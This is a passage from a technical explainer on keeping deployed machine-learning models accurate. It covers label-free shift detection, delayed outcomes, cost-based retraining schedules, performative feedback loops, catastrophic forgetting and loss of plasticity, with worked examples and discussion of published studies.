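- In world B, a new government scheme helps the self-employed, and 80% of them repay. The network is now right 69% of the time.

The applicants are the same in both worlds, and because the weights are frozen, so are the network's predictions and confidences. Any method that uses only the old data and these new inputs and outputs must therefore give the same estimate in both worlds, however much unlabelled data it has. An estimate of 87% is 18 points too high in world B, and the best compromise, 78%, is off by 9 points in each world.

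Garg and colleagues prove a general version of this. Under given assumptions about the drift, the old data and the new inputs determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy only if they also determine how likely each answer is to be correct for a new input. The covariate shift assumption is enough if every new input also occurs in the old data, and the label shift assumption is enough too. But the two assumptions can give different accuracies for the same data.

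In the earlier disease example, 1% of people are sick and 10.8% have the symptom. Suppose the share with the symptom rises to 18%. Under label shift, the disease has spread to 10% of people. Under covariate shift, the symptom has become more common, but people who have it are as likely to be sick as before, and only 1.6% of people are sick. A network that always predicts "healthy" is wrong 10% of the time in the first case and 1.6% in the second. Telling the two cases apart requires knowledge from outside the data, such as whether an epidemic is under way.

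### Recent methods and tests

Researchers have since tried to detect only the harmful shifts. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes several such methods, including one that trains a second model to predict the first one's errors.

*When to Trust a PFN* tests alarms for networks that make predictions from tables of data. Its basic test, which checks only whether the data differ, raised false alarms on four datasets with harmless shifts. The paper then adds a second condition, that the model's confidence must also have fallen, which can only remove alarms. With this condition, the average share of harmless shifts that raised no alarm rose from 0.50 to 0.83. On hospital readmissions the share rose from 0 to 1, but on bank marketing data it stayed at 0.23 because the model's confidence fell even though the shift was harmless. The second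 condition can also suppress a true alarm if the model is overconfident.

The monitor in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) uses disagreement between models instead. It samples many alternative weights for the network's last layer and raises an alarm if some of the resulting models disagree strongly with the deployed one on new inputs. In the earlier example with two temperature sensors, such models agree while the sensors agree and diverge when one sensor develops a fault. But a deployed model that relies only on the working sensor is still right, so disagreement doesn't prove harm. The paper's proof that the monitor detects harmful changes relies on assumptions about the shift and the true answers, so the two-worlds problem remains.

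Another approach is to reproduce the change in old data that have correct answers, as Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) propose in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*. Suppose the average recorded income of a company's customers falls from $40,000 to $35,000. Poorer customers may have joined, or a software fault may have replaced one income in eight with zero. The company can simulate the first cause by counting low-income customers more heavily in the old data, or the second by setting one income in eight to zero, and measure the network's accuracy in each case. In tests with simulated faults, separating the two causes generally improved estimates of both current performance and the benefit of repairing the fault.

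A small number of new answers can correct a label-free estimate. Suppose the estimated error rate is 8% on 10,000 new inputs. Experts label 200 of these inputs, and on those the estimate is 8.5% but the true error rate is 14%. Adding the difference of 5.5 points gives a corrected estimate of 13.5%. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) applies this kind of correction to monitoring. The method raises an alarm only when there is enough evidence that the average loss has risen too far above its original level, and it limits the rate of false alarms. It can distinguish world A from world B because it uses answers from the present.

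### When correct answers arrive late

Delays in learning outcomes affect error monitors most directly. Suppose a lender handles 1,000 applications a month and learns each outcome six months later. If the error rate jumps from 10% to 20%, the network makes 6,000 predictions, including about 600 extra errors, before the lender learns the first outcome that reflects the change. If the monitors have already seen 1,000 results at the old error rate, DDM then needs about another week to detect the change, and ADWIN needs about another four months. Dasari's experiments assume that outcomes are known immediately, and he expects policies that retrain in response to drift to perform worse when outcomes are delayed.

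The earliest outcomes can also be misleading. A lender may learn of a default on a one-year loan in the second month, but it learns that a loan has been repaid only at the end of the year. Defaults are therefore overrepresented in an error rate based on the earliest outcomes. The lender can avoid this by waiting until every loan from a given month has an outcome. It also has to match each outcome to the original prediction, which Nigenda and colleagues' system does with an identifier stored at the time of the request.

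Input tests are as fast as before because they don't need answers, but the team may have to wait six months to learn whether a detected change did any harm. During that time, the team has no direct evidence of a change like the one in world B.

ATC can also produce an estimate immediately, but its threshold comes from answers at least six months old. If the relation between confidence and accuracy has changed since then, the estimate will be wrong without any sign. Once the outcomes arrive, the lender can compare them with the estimates it made at the time. If January's estimate was 82% and July's outcomes show January's accuracy was 74%, the more recent estimates are probably too high as well.

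Paying for correct answers shortens the delay only when someone can already determine them. A radiologist can label a scan the day it is taken, so a hospital can correct its estimates within days. A lender has to wait, because no expert can yet tell whether a new borrower will repay.

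## Choosing when to retrain

Even a team that knows exactly how much accuracy its weights have lost still has to decide whether retraining is worth the cost. A team that retrains too often spends money on weights that are barely better than the old ones, while one that waits too long makes avoidable errors. The best compromise is easy to calculate when staleness grows at a steady rate, but much harder to find otherwise.

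### The best interval when weights age steadily

Let c be the cost of one retraining. Let g be the amount by which the daily cost of staleness grows with each day of age, so that weights a days old cost ga more per day than fresh ones. If a team retrains every τ days, staleness costs gτ²/2 over each interval. The average daily cost is therefore

c/τ + gτ/2.

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. The sum is smallest where its slope, −c/τ² + g/2, is zero:

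τ* = √(2c/g).

Suppose a network makes 1,000 predictions a day, each error costs $10, and staleness adds 0.02 percentage points to the error rate every day. Then g is 1,000 × $10 × 0.0002, or $2. If retraining costs $2,000, the best interval is √2,000, or about 45 days.

| Interval | Retraining, per day | Staleness, per day | Total, per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 days | $133 | $15 | $148 |
| 30 days | $67 | $30 | $97 |
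| 45 days | $44 | $45 | $89 |
| 90 days | $22 | $90 | $112 |
| 365 days | $5 | $365 | $370 |

Retraining at half or twice the best interval raises the total by only 25%, and an estimate of g has to be wrong by a factor of four to put the interval that far off. A rough estimate is therefore good enough, but it has to include only the error caused by staleness. If the task is also getting harder, part of the rise in the old weights' error rate comes from that, and a team that puts the whole rise into the formula will retrain too often.

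Slow retraining also raises the cost. If new weights enter service ℓ days after their training data ends, they are ℓ days older throughout their use, and the average daily cost becomes c/τ + g(ℓ + τ/2). The delay adds gℓ to the daily cost of every schedule, so the best interval stays the same. With a delay of 20 days, gℓ is $40. Halving the delay would save $20 a day, while moving from a 30-day to a 45-day schedule saves only $7 a day.

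Staleness can level off if the distribution only moves back and forth within limits. In the same example, it might level off at $60 a day after 30 days. Never retraining then costs $60 a day in the long run, less than any retraining schedule. In general, if staleness levels off at M a day, retraining pays only if M is greater than √(2cg), which is about $89 here.

### A cost for any pattern of drift

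After an abrupt change, a team should retrain once, as soon as it has enough new data, and a regular interval is the wrong kind of answer. Regol and colleagues use a more general cost that allows any pattern of drift. They divide time into T periods, and in each one the team either retrains or keeps its weights. The total cost is

eN × (α × number of retrainings + sum of the error rates in periods 1 to T),

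where N is the number of predictions per period, e is the cost of an error, and each error rate is that of the weights in use at the time. The ratio α = c/(eN) is the price of a retraining expressed as an error rate. With 30-day periods in the example above, eN is $300,000 and α is about 0.0067. A retraining pays for itself if it lowers the error rate by 0.67 percentage points in total, added up over the periods in which the new weights are in use.

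In an example with four periods, a model's error rate is 10% in the period when the team trains it and rises by two percentage points in each later period. The existing weights come from period 0, and α is 0.05, or five percentage points.

| Periods with retraining | Error rates in periods 1 to 4 | Errors | Retraining | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12, 14, 16, 18 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| 3 | 12, 14, 10, 12 | 48 | 5 | 53 |
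| 2 and 4 | 12, 10, 12, 10 | 44 | 10 | 54 |
| All four | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 40 | 20 | 60 |

One retraining is best, and doing it in period 2 instead of period 3 costs the same.

Regol and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the number of retrainings in the best schedule. Let L be the largest difference in error rate, on any period's data, between two models trained one period apart. It is 0.02 in this example. If a schedule already has r retrainings, a further one at the end can serve for at most T − r periods and can be at most T − r periods newer than the weights it replaces. It therefore saves at most L(T − r)², and it isn't worth having if that is less than α. They conclude that the best number of retrainings is at most

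T − √(α/L).

This published limit is one too low. If α falls to 0.005 in the example, the formula gives 3.5, which allows at most three retrainings. But retraining in all four periods costs 42 points in total, and skipping any one of them raises the total to at least 43.5. The argument supports a limit of T + 1 − √(α/L), which gives 4.5.

Either version is only a rough check on whether retraining could ever be worthwhile. On one artificial dataset, Regol and colleagues found that the best schedule had no retraining once α reached about 0.5, but their limit ruled out retraining only above 0.96. They also had to estimate L from the largest difference in the data, which a team would not know in advance.

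### Forecasting the accuracy of future models

To find the best schedule, a team would need the error rates of future models on future data. Regol and colleagues forecast them with a method called the Uncertainty-Performance Forecaster (UPF). It starts with seven past periods, which give 21 measured error rates, one for each pairing of a model with data from a later period. A linear regression then predicts the error rate for any other pair from four variables: the model's period, the data's period, the gap between them, and how far the average input moved between the two latest periods. The method turns each prediction into a probability distribution over values between 0 and 1 and refits the regression as new results arrive.

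In each period, UPF compares the distributions of total remaining cost for retraining now and for keeping the current weights, and chooses the option with the lower 95th percentile. Suppose keeping the weights has a median cost of 0.50 and a 95th percentile of 0.70, while retraining has a median of 0.52 and a 95th percentile of 0.60. UPF retrains because the lower 95th percentile limits the risk of a high cost. In the tests, this rule gave lower costs than comparing medians on five of six datasets.

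UPF treats its forecast errors as independent, but if drift speeds up, all the forecasts for old weights will be too low at once. Over eight periods, the standard deviation of the sum is 2.8 times that of a single forecast if the errors are independent, and eight times if they are perfectly correlated. The 95th percentile may therefore be much too low when drift speeds up, which is when caution matters most.

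Regol and colleagues tested UPF over eight periods on each of seven datasets, at ten values of α ranging from free retraining to a price at which no retraining pays. They compared it with several drift detectors and with CARA, an earlier cost-aware method. UPF had the lowest average cost on six datasets, and CARA was slightly better on flight delays. Results for electricity prices show how the methods respond to the price of retraining:

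| Method | Retrainings, α = 0.1 | Cost, α = 0.1 | Retrainings, α = 0.9 | Cost, α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect foresight | 5.6 | 1.93 | 0 | 2.68 |
| UPF | 2.5 | 2.24 | 0.1 | 2.69 |
| CARA | 0.3 | 2.73 | 0 | 2.78 |
| ADWIN | 1.0 | 2.47 | 1.0 | 3.27 |

ADWIN retrained equally often at both retraining costs because it doesn't take cost as an input. UPF responded to the cost, but at the lower one it still retrained less than half as often as it should have.

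UPF's advantage varied widely. On a set of spam reviews, its cost was almost the same as CARA's (0.1293 and 0.1294). The largest gain was on photographs of wild animals, the only one of the seven datasets on which the models were neural networks. UPF's cost there was 3.05, compared with 3.74 for the next best method and 2.50 for perfect foresight, but this result comes from only three trials. A preliminary test on the yearbook portraits from *Wild-Time* also favored UPF, with a cost of 0.012 compared with 0.020 for the best version of CARA. On game reviews, when the cost of retraining was low, UPF retrained about as often as it should have but at the wrong times, and methods that retrained more often did better.

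A team also has to estimate α. When Regol and colleagues gave UPF a wrong value of α on the game reviews, costs rose by more than 1% only when the value was far off, and overestimates raised costs more than underestimates did. As with the simple formula, a rough estimate seems to be enough.

### Staleness where users ask questions

*Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* introduced CARA, which estimates the benefit of retraining from recent errors instead of forecasts. CARA weights each error on recent labelled data according to how similar its input is to current queries, because the benefit also depends on what users are asking. For example, an estate agency whose customers ask only about mansions gains little from retraining after the price of studio apartments changes.

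The operator specifies how many wrong answers they would accept to avoid retraining once. For example, they might accept 150 to avoid a retraining that takes five seconds. CARA counts each retraining as that many wrong answers and searches past data for the staleness threshold that would have given the lowest total. It then retrains whenever staleness exceeds that threshold. Other versions use a threshold on accumulated staleness or look for the best fixed interval between retrainings.

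The objection that CARA assumes constant difficulty arises because it subtracts the old model's loss on its training data from that model's current loss. In the earlier sales forecast, it would count six points of staleness instead of one. If retraining cost the equivalent of three points, CARA would retrain for a gain of only one. Subtracting a fresh model's loss on the current data would avoid this problem. That loss is the same whatever the schedule, so subtracting it would not change which schedule has the lowest total cost. Regol and colleagues left out the subtraction when they ran CARA, so their comparison does not measure how much this flaw matters.

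On three real datasets, total cost was higher than with perfect foresight by 6% to 26% for CARA's threshold version, 74% to 286% for ADWIN, and 57% to 157% for DDM. The comparison favors CARA, because it uses CARA's own estimate of staleness and because ADWIN and DDM don't account for the cost of retraining. On the electricity data, never retraining the model raised total cost by only 17% over perfect foresight, far less than either detector did.

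The paper's claim in its abstract that CARA is also more accurate than the detectors held when the retraining cost was low, but not on average over all the retraining costs tested. ADWIN answered 72%, 62% and 80% of queries correctly on the three datasets, compared with 70%, 60% and 70% for the best version of CARA on each. CARA had lower total costs on the electricity and forest data because it retrained far less often and accepted more errors, which is reasonable only if the operator has set the retraining cost correctly. These tests used random forests, so the figures may not carry over to neural networks.

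### Fixed schedules and alarms

Many teams retrain on a fixed schedule or whenever an alarm goes off, without ever estimating a price. Dasari compared these policies in 3,933 simulated runs, with a limited number of retrainings and a delay before new weights went into use.

Most runs used artificial streams of 10,000 examples with a change in the correct answers at the midpoint. The change was abrupt, gradual over 1,000 examples, or recurring, with the old and new rules alternating every 1,000 examples. Each run had a budget of 5, 10 or 20 retrainings. In the main tests, training and deployment together took 11, 105 or 520 examples, during which the old weights stayed in use. The policies were:

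- a fixed schedule that spreads the budget evenly over the stream;
- an error threshold, which triggers retraining when more than 27% of the last 200 predictions are wrong;
- retraining after an ADWIN alarm;
- no retraining.

The table shows average accuracy after the change when the weights were frozen between retrainings.

| Policy | Abrupt | Gradual | Recurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
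| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| No retraining | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The fixed schedule led the other two retraining policies by 8.6 to 16 points under abrupt and gradual drift. Under recurring drift, the error threshold led the schedule by 4.1 points, but the difference could be due to chance. An alarm has an advantage under recurring drift because it tends to come soon after each switch, while a schedule matches the switches only by luck.

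The choice of policy mattered much less when the model also made an incremental update after every example. On the artificial streams, all four policies had an accuracy of about 77%, including the one that never retrained. None of Dasari's 54 comparisons between policies in this mode showed a difference large enough to meet his standard for practical importance. By the time a policy triggered a retraining, the incremental updates had already adapted the model.

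Incremental updates raised the fixed schedule's accuracy from 84% to 96% on data about network attacks, but left it at 70% on loan data. The model that was never fully retrained did slightly better on the loan data, at 71.5%, because each full retraining used only a small set of recent examples and discarded some of what the model had already learned.

### Why the alarms did badly

The error threshold often used up its retraining budget before the drift began. With the shortest delay, it triggered an average of 11.7 retrainings before the change, equal to the average budget, and none afterward, when retraining could have helped. Its accuracy after an abrupt change was 49.3%, about the same as with no retraining.

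Chance alone may explain much of this. Before the drift, the error rate was about 23.8%, only 3.2 points below the 27% threshold. Even if nothing changes, the error rate over 200 predictions has a standard deviation of about three points, so any one window has roughly a one in seven chance of exceeding the threshold. The first half of the stream contains 25 separate windows of 200 examples, so there is about a 98% chance that at least one of them exceeds it.

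ADWIN had the opposite problem. It missed much of the gradual drift and used only 30% of its budget there, even with frozen weights.

The simulator did not allow a new retraining to start while another was in progress, so the error threshold performed much better when retraining was slow. With the longest delay, the threshold triggered 3.7 retrainings before an abrupt change and 4.2 after it, and its accuracy rose to 71.7%, about the same as the fixed schedule's. Most of the schedule's lead therefore came from runs with shorter delays, in which the threshold had wasted its budget. A minimum wait between retrainings might have removed much of the difference.

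The same rule affected the fixed schedule. With a budget of 20, it was supposed to retrain every 500 examples, but with the longest delay each retraining took 520. At every second scheduled time the previous retraining was still running, so the simulator skipped the new one, and only about ten of the 20 took place. Similarly, a team that schedules weekly retraining will get new weights only every two weeks if the process takes eight days. Dasari recommends keeping the total delay shorter than the interval. A team could also start each retraining as soon as the last one finishes, which would have allowed about 19 retrainings in this example.

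Slow retraining had little effect on the schedule's accuracy after a single change. Moving from the shortest to the longest delay lowered accuracy by less than one point under abrupt or gradual drift. Under recurring drift it lowered accuracy by 4.9 points, because a delay of 520 examples lasts half the time between switches.

### How far the experiment applies

Dasari's study is a single-author preprint that uses a linear classifier. Incremental updates and full retraining adjust the same few weights in such a model, and do so similarly. Large neural networks may respond quite differently to small updates, so the finding that retraining policy stops mattering may not hold for them.

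The experiment's assumption that answers arrive immediately favours both the incremental updates and the alarms, since late answers would delay them. The fixed schedule needs answers only for training, not for deciding when to retrain.

The artificial streams also favour a schedule because each has a fixed budget and one main change, always at the midpoint, when a schedule still has about half its budget left. A real team's budget is usually renewed every year, so a few wasted retrainings would not permanently stop it from retraining. The tests on real data are also less independent than they seem, because Dasari added the same artificial drift patterns to the data and used only three versions of each stream.

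Nigenda and colleagues got the opposite result in a simulation in their paper on Amazon's monitoring service. Their model predicts y = ax + b from a single input x. After every 100 examples, both a and b change by a random amount with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. One policy retrains at regular intervals, and the other retrains when the error over the last 100 examples exceeds a threshold. For the same number of retrainings, the threshold policy had clearly lower errors.

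The two results are compatible, because the Amazon simulation removes everything that made alarms fail in Dasari's. Its correct answers contain no noise, so an up-to-date model makes no errors and every error is a sign of staleness. If a and b have each moved by 1, the typical error jumps from 0 to 1.4, which any lower threshold would catch. Retraining is also instant and gives exactly the right values of a and b. Under these conditions, a threshold skips retraining when the changes are small and triggers it when they are large. Dasari's model was wrong nearly a quarter of the time even before the drift, so its errors were a much less reliable signal.

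The cost-aware methods fall between these extremes. In tests by Regol and colleagues, CARA's threshold version had lower costs than its fixed-interval version on six of the seven datasets. They used past data to set both versions, so the threshold was less likely to react to ordinary noise. An alarm can therefore work better than a schedule if a team tunes it on its own past data and accounts for the cost of each retraining, but an untested alarm can be worse than no alarm.

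A team can also respond to an alarm by recalibrating the model, which takes less work than retraining and adjusts the predicted probabilities without changing how the model ranks cases. Rahman and Tabassum (2026) included this option in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, where they simulated nine years of lending decisions with a decision-tree model. A model that was never updated had an average AUROC of 0.608, and yearly retraining raised it to 0.661. A policy that responded to drift reached 0.641, about 60% of that improvement, with two recalibrations and one retraining instead of nine.

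This is weak evidence for the policy, since Rahman and Tabassum chose its thresholds already knowing what happened in the same nine years. It does suggest that well-timed retraining has strongly diminishing returns. Whether the last 0.02 of AUROC is worth eight more retrainings depends on how many loans the lender makes and what each mistake costs.

### When the model causes the drift

A model's predictions can themselves cause drift by changing the outcomes they are about, whereas all these methods treat drift as coming from outside the model. If a lender predicts that a borrower is risky and charges a higher interest rate, the higher payments make default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies this effect. Retraining can either stabilize this feedback or make it worse.

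For example, a website might publish a single predicted price, θ, for a used phone. Sellers partly follow the prediction, so the average price becomes 10 + εθ, where ε measures the prediction's influence. The website retrains by setting θ to the latest average price. The first model is trained on prices from before the website published anything, when θ was effectively 0, so it predicts 10.

If ε is 0.5, sellers respond to this prediction by charging 15 on average. The next model predicts 15, which raises the average to 17.5, and the one after that predicts 17.5. The predictions approach 20. A prediction of 20 leads to an average price of 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20, so retraining no longer changes the prediction. If ε is 1.2, the predictions are 10, 22, 36.4 and 53.7, and they grow without limit.

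The interval formula does not apply to this kind of staleness, which depends on the number of retrainings and not on age. With ε = 0.5, a prediction of 10 is too low by 5 as soon as sellers have responded to it, and it is still too low by 5 a year later. Each retraining halves the gap. The website should therefore retrain a few times in quick succession and stop when the remaining gap is too small to justify another retraining. With ε = 1.2, each retraining makes the gap 20% larger, so the website would do better to stop retraining immediately.

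Perdomo and colleagues give a general condition for repeated retraining to settle down. It uses three quantities:

- ε, the sensitivity of the data to the weights: if the weights move by a distance d, the distribution moves by at most εd, measured by how far its probability has to shift on average;
- γ, the minimum curvature of the loss as the weights change;
- β, a limit on how fast the slope of the loss can change when the weights or the data change.

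If ε is less than γ/β, repeated retraining converges to a single stable set of weights. Each retraining multiplies the distance to those weights by at most εβ/γ. For the squared error in the phone example, γ and β are both 2, so the condition is ε < 1. A neural network's loss, as a function of its weights, usually has no positive lower bound on its curvature, so this guarantee does not cover ordinary deep networks, although retraining them may still converge in practice.

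Stable weights are not always the best ones. Suppose ε is 0.5 and higher predictions also make prices more varied, with a standard deviation of 0.1θ. Retraining still leads to 20, where the average squared error is 4.00. A prediction of 19.2 would give 3.85, because the smaller spread reduces the error by more than being slightly off the average adds to it. Ordinary retraining can't find this value because it fits the latest data as if the next prediction had no effect on prices.

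Influence can also work in the opposite direction. If a navigation app predicts that a road will be clear, drivers take it and it fills up. Suppose the average outcome is 10 − 1.5θ. Starting from 0, full retraining gives predictions of 10, −5 and 17.5, which swing more and more widely around the stable value of 4. Moving halfway towards the new average each time gives 5, 3.75 and about 4.06, and the predictions soon settle at 4. Smaller steps help here because full retraining overshoots. They would not help with the phone prices with ε = 1.2, where every step towards the new average leads further from the stable value.

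This kind of drift looks like any other from the outside, and an alarm that triggers retraining may keep the cycle going. A team can check for it by randomly assigning users to the old or new weights over the same period. Outside events affect both groups equally, so a lasting difference in their outcomes must come from the predictions. The test can miss effects that spread between the groups, as when all drivers share the same roads.

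## Updating the weights and what an update can break

A team that decides to retrain can start from random weights or from the old ones, and can train on all its data or only on the newest. These choices determine how much computation the update takes and how much the network retains of what it learned before. Any update can also cause problems elsewhere, because people and other software may rely on how the network behaved with its old weights.

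### Three ways to update

| Method | What it keeps | What it can lose | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random start, old and new data | The old examples | The work done in earlier training | Highest |
| Old weights, old and new data | The old examples and the old weights | Some accuracy on unseen inputs | Usually lower |
| Old weights, new data only | The old weights, as a starting point | Much of what the network learned from older data | Lowest |

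Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) write in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* that the most common way to add substantial new data is to retrain from scratch on the old and new data together. They add that each retraining of a large language model may cost millions of dollars. The cost builds up because each retraining goes through all the earlier data again. If a million examples arrive each year, a team that retrains yearly on everything trains on 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 million examples in ten years, not counting repeated passes. A team that trains only on new data trains on 10 million.

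Storage cost is rarely the reason to drop old data. Verwimp, Hacohen and Tuytelaars (2025) estimate in *Same accuracy, twice as fast* that the disks for ImageNet-21k, a large image collection, cost about a fiftieth as much as training a large network on it once. However, expiry rules require some organisations to delete old data.

Continuing to train the old weights on all the old and new data can take much less computation than retraining from scratch. In *TiC-CLIP*, Garg, Farajtabar and colleagues (2023) did this with CLIP models, which match images to captions, using successive years of web data. The results were similar to those of retraining from scratch every year, with 2.7 times less computation.

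### Forgetting

Training on new data alone takes even less compute, but it can cause forgetting. Suppose a team takes the straight line fitted earlier to y = x² for inputs between 0 and 1 and continues training it only on inputs between 1 and 2. Each step lowers the error on the new inputs, but the loss doesn't include the old ones, and the error on them rises from 0.006 to 1.34.

| Training data | Resulting line | Error on 0–1 | Error on 1–2 |
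|---|---|---|---|
| Old inputs only | x − 1/6 | 0.006 | 1.34 |
| New inputs only | 3x − 13/6 | 1.34 | 0.006 |
| Both, in equal numbers | 2x − 2/3 | 0.089 | 0.089 |

Training generally moves the weights against the gradient, the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each weight. If g_old and g_new are the gradients of the old and new losses, a small step of size η against g_new changes the old loss by about −η g_old · g_new. The old loss falls if the gradients point in similar directions and rises if they point in opposite directions. The damage is slight at first because the old weights lie near a minimum of the old loss, where g_old is close to zero, but it grows as the weights move away from that minimum.

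A parabola with the weights 0, 0 and 1 would forget nothing here, because it already fits the new data. Its g_new is zero, so the weights don't change. Forgetting therefore depends on how far training on the new data moves the weights, and on whether the network can fit both sets of data at once.

Replay, the simplest remedy, mixes old examples into the new training data. Training then reduces the error on both, as in the last row of the table. The line there is a compromise because it can't fit both ranges, but a network with more capacity might fit both well. Verwimp and colleagues found that using equal numbers of old and new examples in each batch worked no better than sampling in proportion to the data. Results did improve when they drew the easiest tenth and the hardest tenth of the old examples only a tenth as often as the others. The network had nothing left to learn from the easiest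 examples and never learned the hardest.

Elastic weight consolidation, or EWC, doesn't need the old examples once the old training is over. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016) introduced it and compares it to a spring that holds each weight near its old value. The springs are stiffer for the weights that matter more to the old task. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) gives the loss as

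L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) × the sum over all weights i of F_i(θ_i − θ*_i)²,

where θ_i is a weight, θ*_i is its value after the old training, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. F_i is the weight's importance, known as its Fisher information. To estimate it, a program measures how steeply the log of the probability of the correct answer changes with θ_i, squares that slope, and averages over old examples. In that study's experiments on small photographs, 200 examples were enough.

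For example, suppose a network has two weights, both equal to 1 after the old training, with importances F₁ = 4 and F₂ = 1. The new task has the loss (θ₁ + θ₂ − 4)². Ordinary training raises both weights to 2. If the old loss grows by half of F_i times each squared change, it rises by 2.5. With the penalty at λ = 0.5, training ends at about 1.33 and 2.33, so the less important weight changes more. The old loss then rises by only 1.1, but the new loss is 0.11 instead of zero.

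The EWC penalty is an approximation that treats each weight separately and is accurate only near the old values. It also gets harder to satisfy as tasks accumulate. *Life-long phishing attack detection using continual learning* reports that EWC had difficulty keeping performance high on old tasks as their number grew. *NeuMoSync* (2026) found that networks trained with EWC lost much of their ability to learn new tasks.

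Replay and elastic weight consolidation (EWC) both assume that the old answers are still right. If the rule changes from x² to x² + 1, replaying old examples teaches the network answers that are now wrong, and EWC protects the weights that produce them. After concept drift, a team has to relabel or discard the affected examples, and the network should forget some of what it learned.

### Why old weights can be a bad start

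A deep network's loss has many minima, and starting from the old weights can lead training to a worse one, even with all the old data available. This doesn't happen when fitting a straight line, because the loss has a single minimum and the starting point doesn't affect the result.

Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, trained networks on a random half of a dataset and then continued training on the full dataset, which they call a warm start. They compared these networks with ones trained on the full dataset from random weights. Both halves came from the same distribution, so drift could not have affected the results. The table shows accuracy on held-out images for networks trained with Adam, a common training algorithm.

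| Model and images | Random start | Warm start |
|---|---|---|
| Residual network, CIFAR-10 | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| Residual network, CIFAR-100 | 41.4% | 35.0% |
| Residual network, house numbers | 93.6% | 93.5% |
| Multilayer perceptron, house numbers | 76.7% | 69.4% |
| Logistic regression, CIFAR-10 | 33.8% | 33.3% |

The residual networks fitted their CIFAR-10 training images equally well whether they started from the old weights or from scratch, so a team that looked only at the training error would miss the problem. A few passes over the first half of the images were enough to cause damage. Some combinations of learning rate and batch size closed the gap, but then training took about as long as from scratch, and the final weights correlated little with the old ones.

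Ash and Adams point to an imbalance in the gradients. A network that already fits half its data gets almost no gradient from that half, so the new examples dominate. Their remedy, called shrink and perturb, sets each starting weight to

s × (old weight) + a small random number,

with s between 0 and 1. In a network of ReLU layers without added constants or normalization, shrinking the weights leaves the predicted class unchanged but makes the network less confident. Suppose such a network has three layers and gives the right class a score 6 points above the only alternative, which corresponds to a probability of 99.8%. With s = 0.6, the difference shrinks by a factor of 0.6³ to about 1.3, and the probability falls to 79%. The familiar example now has a substantial loss again, so it contributes to the gradient alongside the new ones.

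When images arrived in batches of 1,000, shrinking with s = 0.6 matched the accuracy of training from scratch and took much less time. These experiments left out learning-rate schedules and random changes to the training images, which are both standard in practice. Verwimp and colleagues used both and still found that, when a network trained on 70 classes had to learn 30 more, simply continuing to train it was slower and less accurate than training from scratch. They then combined shrink and perturb with three other changes: a penalty that keeps weights near their original random values, less frequent use of the easiest and hardest old examples, and a shorter learning-rate schedule. All four together matched the accuracy of training from scratch with 2.7 times less computation.

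The damage varies between networks and datasets. *Slow and Steady Wins the Race* (2024) reports substantially more damage in VGG, a large convolutional network, on a varied set of photographs than in a simple network on handwritten digits. In *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling* (2025), penalties on the weights were enough to remove the damage in most small networks but did not help VGG-16, where shrink and perturb worked well. *Step Out and Seek Around* (2024) notes that researchers tested most such remedies on small datasets with all the old data available. The CLIP models did well without any remedy, possibly because web data are too plentiful for a network to fit perfectly before the next batch arrives. To check for damage in its own network, a team can train another version from scratch and compare the two.

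### Loss of plasticity over many updates

Dohare and colleagues studied what happens when training continues through thousands of tasks. Each task was to tell apart two randomly paired classes from the 1,000 in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. One task might be to tell cats from houses and the next to tell stop signs from school buses. For each task, the network made 250 passes over 1,200 training images and then classified 200 new ones. The researchers reset the output layer's weights to zero before each task but kept the other weights. Because the pairs were random, tasks did not get harder on average, so a fall in accuracy meant that the network was learning less well.

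Accuracy reached 88% on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, it had fallen to about the level of a linear model or lower at every learning rate tested. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reports a fall from 89% to 77%.

Another of their experiments is closer to ordinary retraining. A residual network learned the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 in rounds, each of which added five new classes to all the earlier ones. Up to 40 classes, it was more accurate than a network trained from scratch on the same images. It then fell behind, and with all 100 classes it was 5% less accurate. Including the old data in each round prevented ordinary forgetting but not the loss of plasticity.

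As training went on, more of the network's units became almost inactive. A ReLU unit that outputs zero for every input also has a zero gradient, so further training on those inputs can't reactivate it. Growing weights may also contribute to plasticity loss, which *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) links to smaller effective training steps. A step of 0.01 changes a weight of 0.1 by 10%, but a weight of 10 by only 0.1%.

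The remedy that Dohare and colleagues propose, continual backpropagation, replaces the least useful units during training:

1. After each training step, multiply the size of a unit's output by the total size of its outgoing weights. Add 1% of the result to 99% of the unit's previous utility.
2. In each layer, find the units that are older than a set number of steps.
3. At a very low rate, pick the one with the lowest utility, give it new random incoming weights, and set its outgoing weights to zero.

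The zero outgoing weights keep the new unit from changing the network's output before it has learned anything. The age limit protects the unit from immediate replacement, since its utility starts at zero. In a layer of 512 units with a replacement rate of 0.00001, the method replaces about one unit every 200 steps. With this method, the network on CIFAR-100 lost no plasticity and ended at 76.1%. A penalty on large weights and a version of shrink and perturb also worked on the ImageNet tasks. Dropout and normalization, two popular training techniques, made the loss of plasticity worse.

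A team that updates its weights monthly would take 167 years to make 2,000 updates, although each update might involve more training than a single ImageNet task. Dohare and colleagues say that loss of plasticity may not occur over a small number of tasks.

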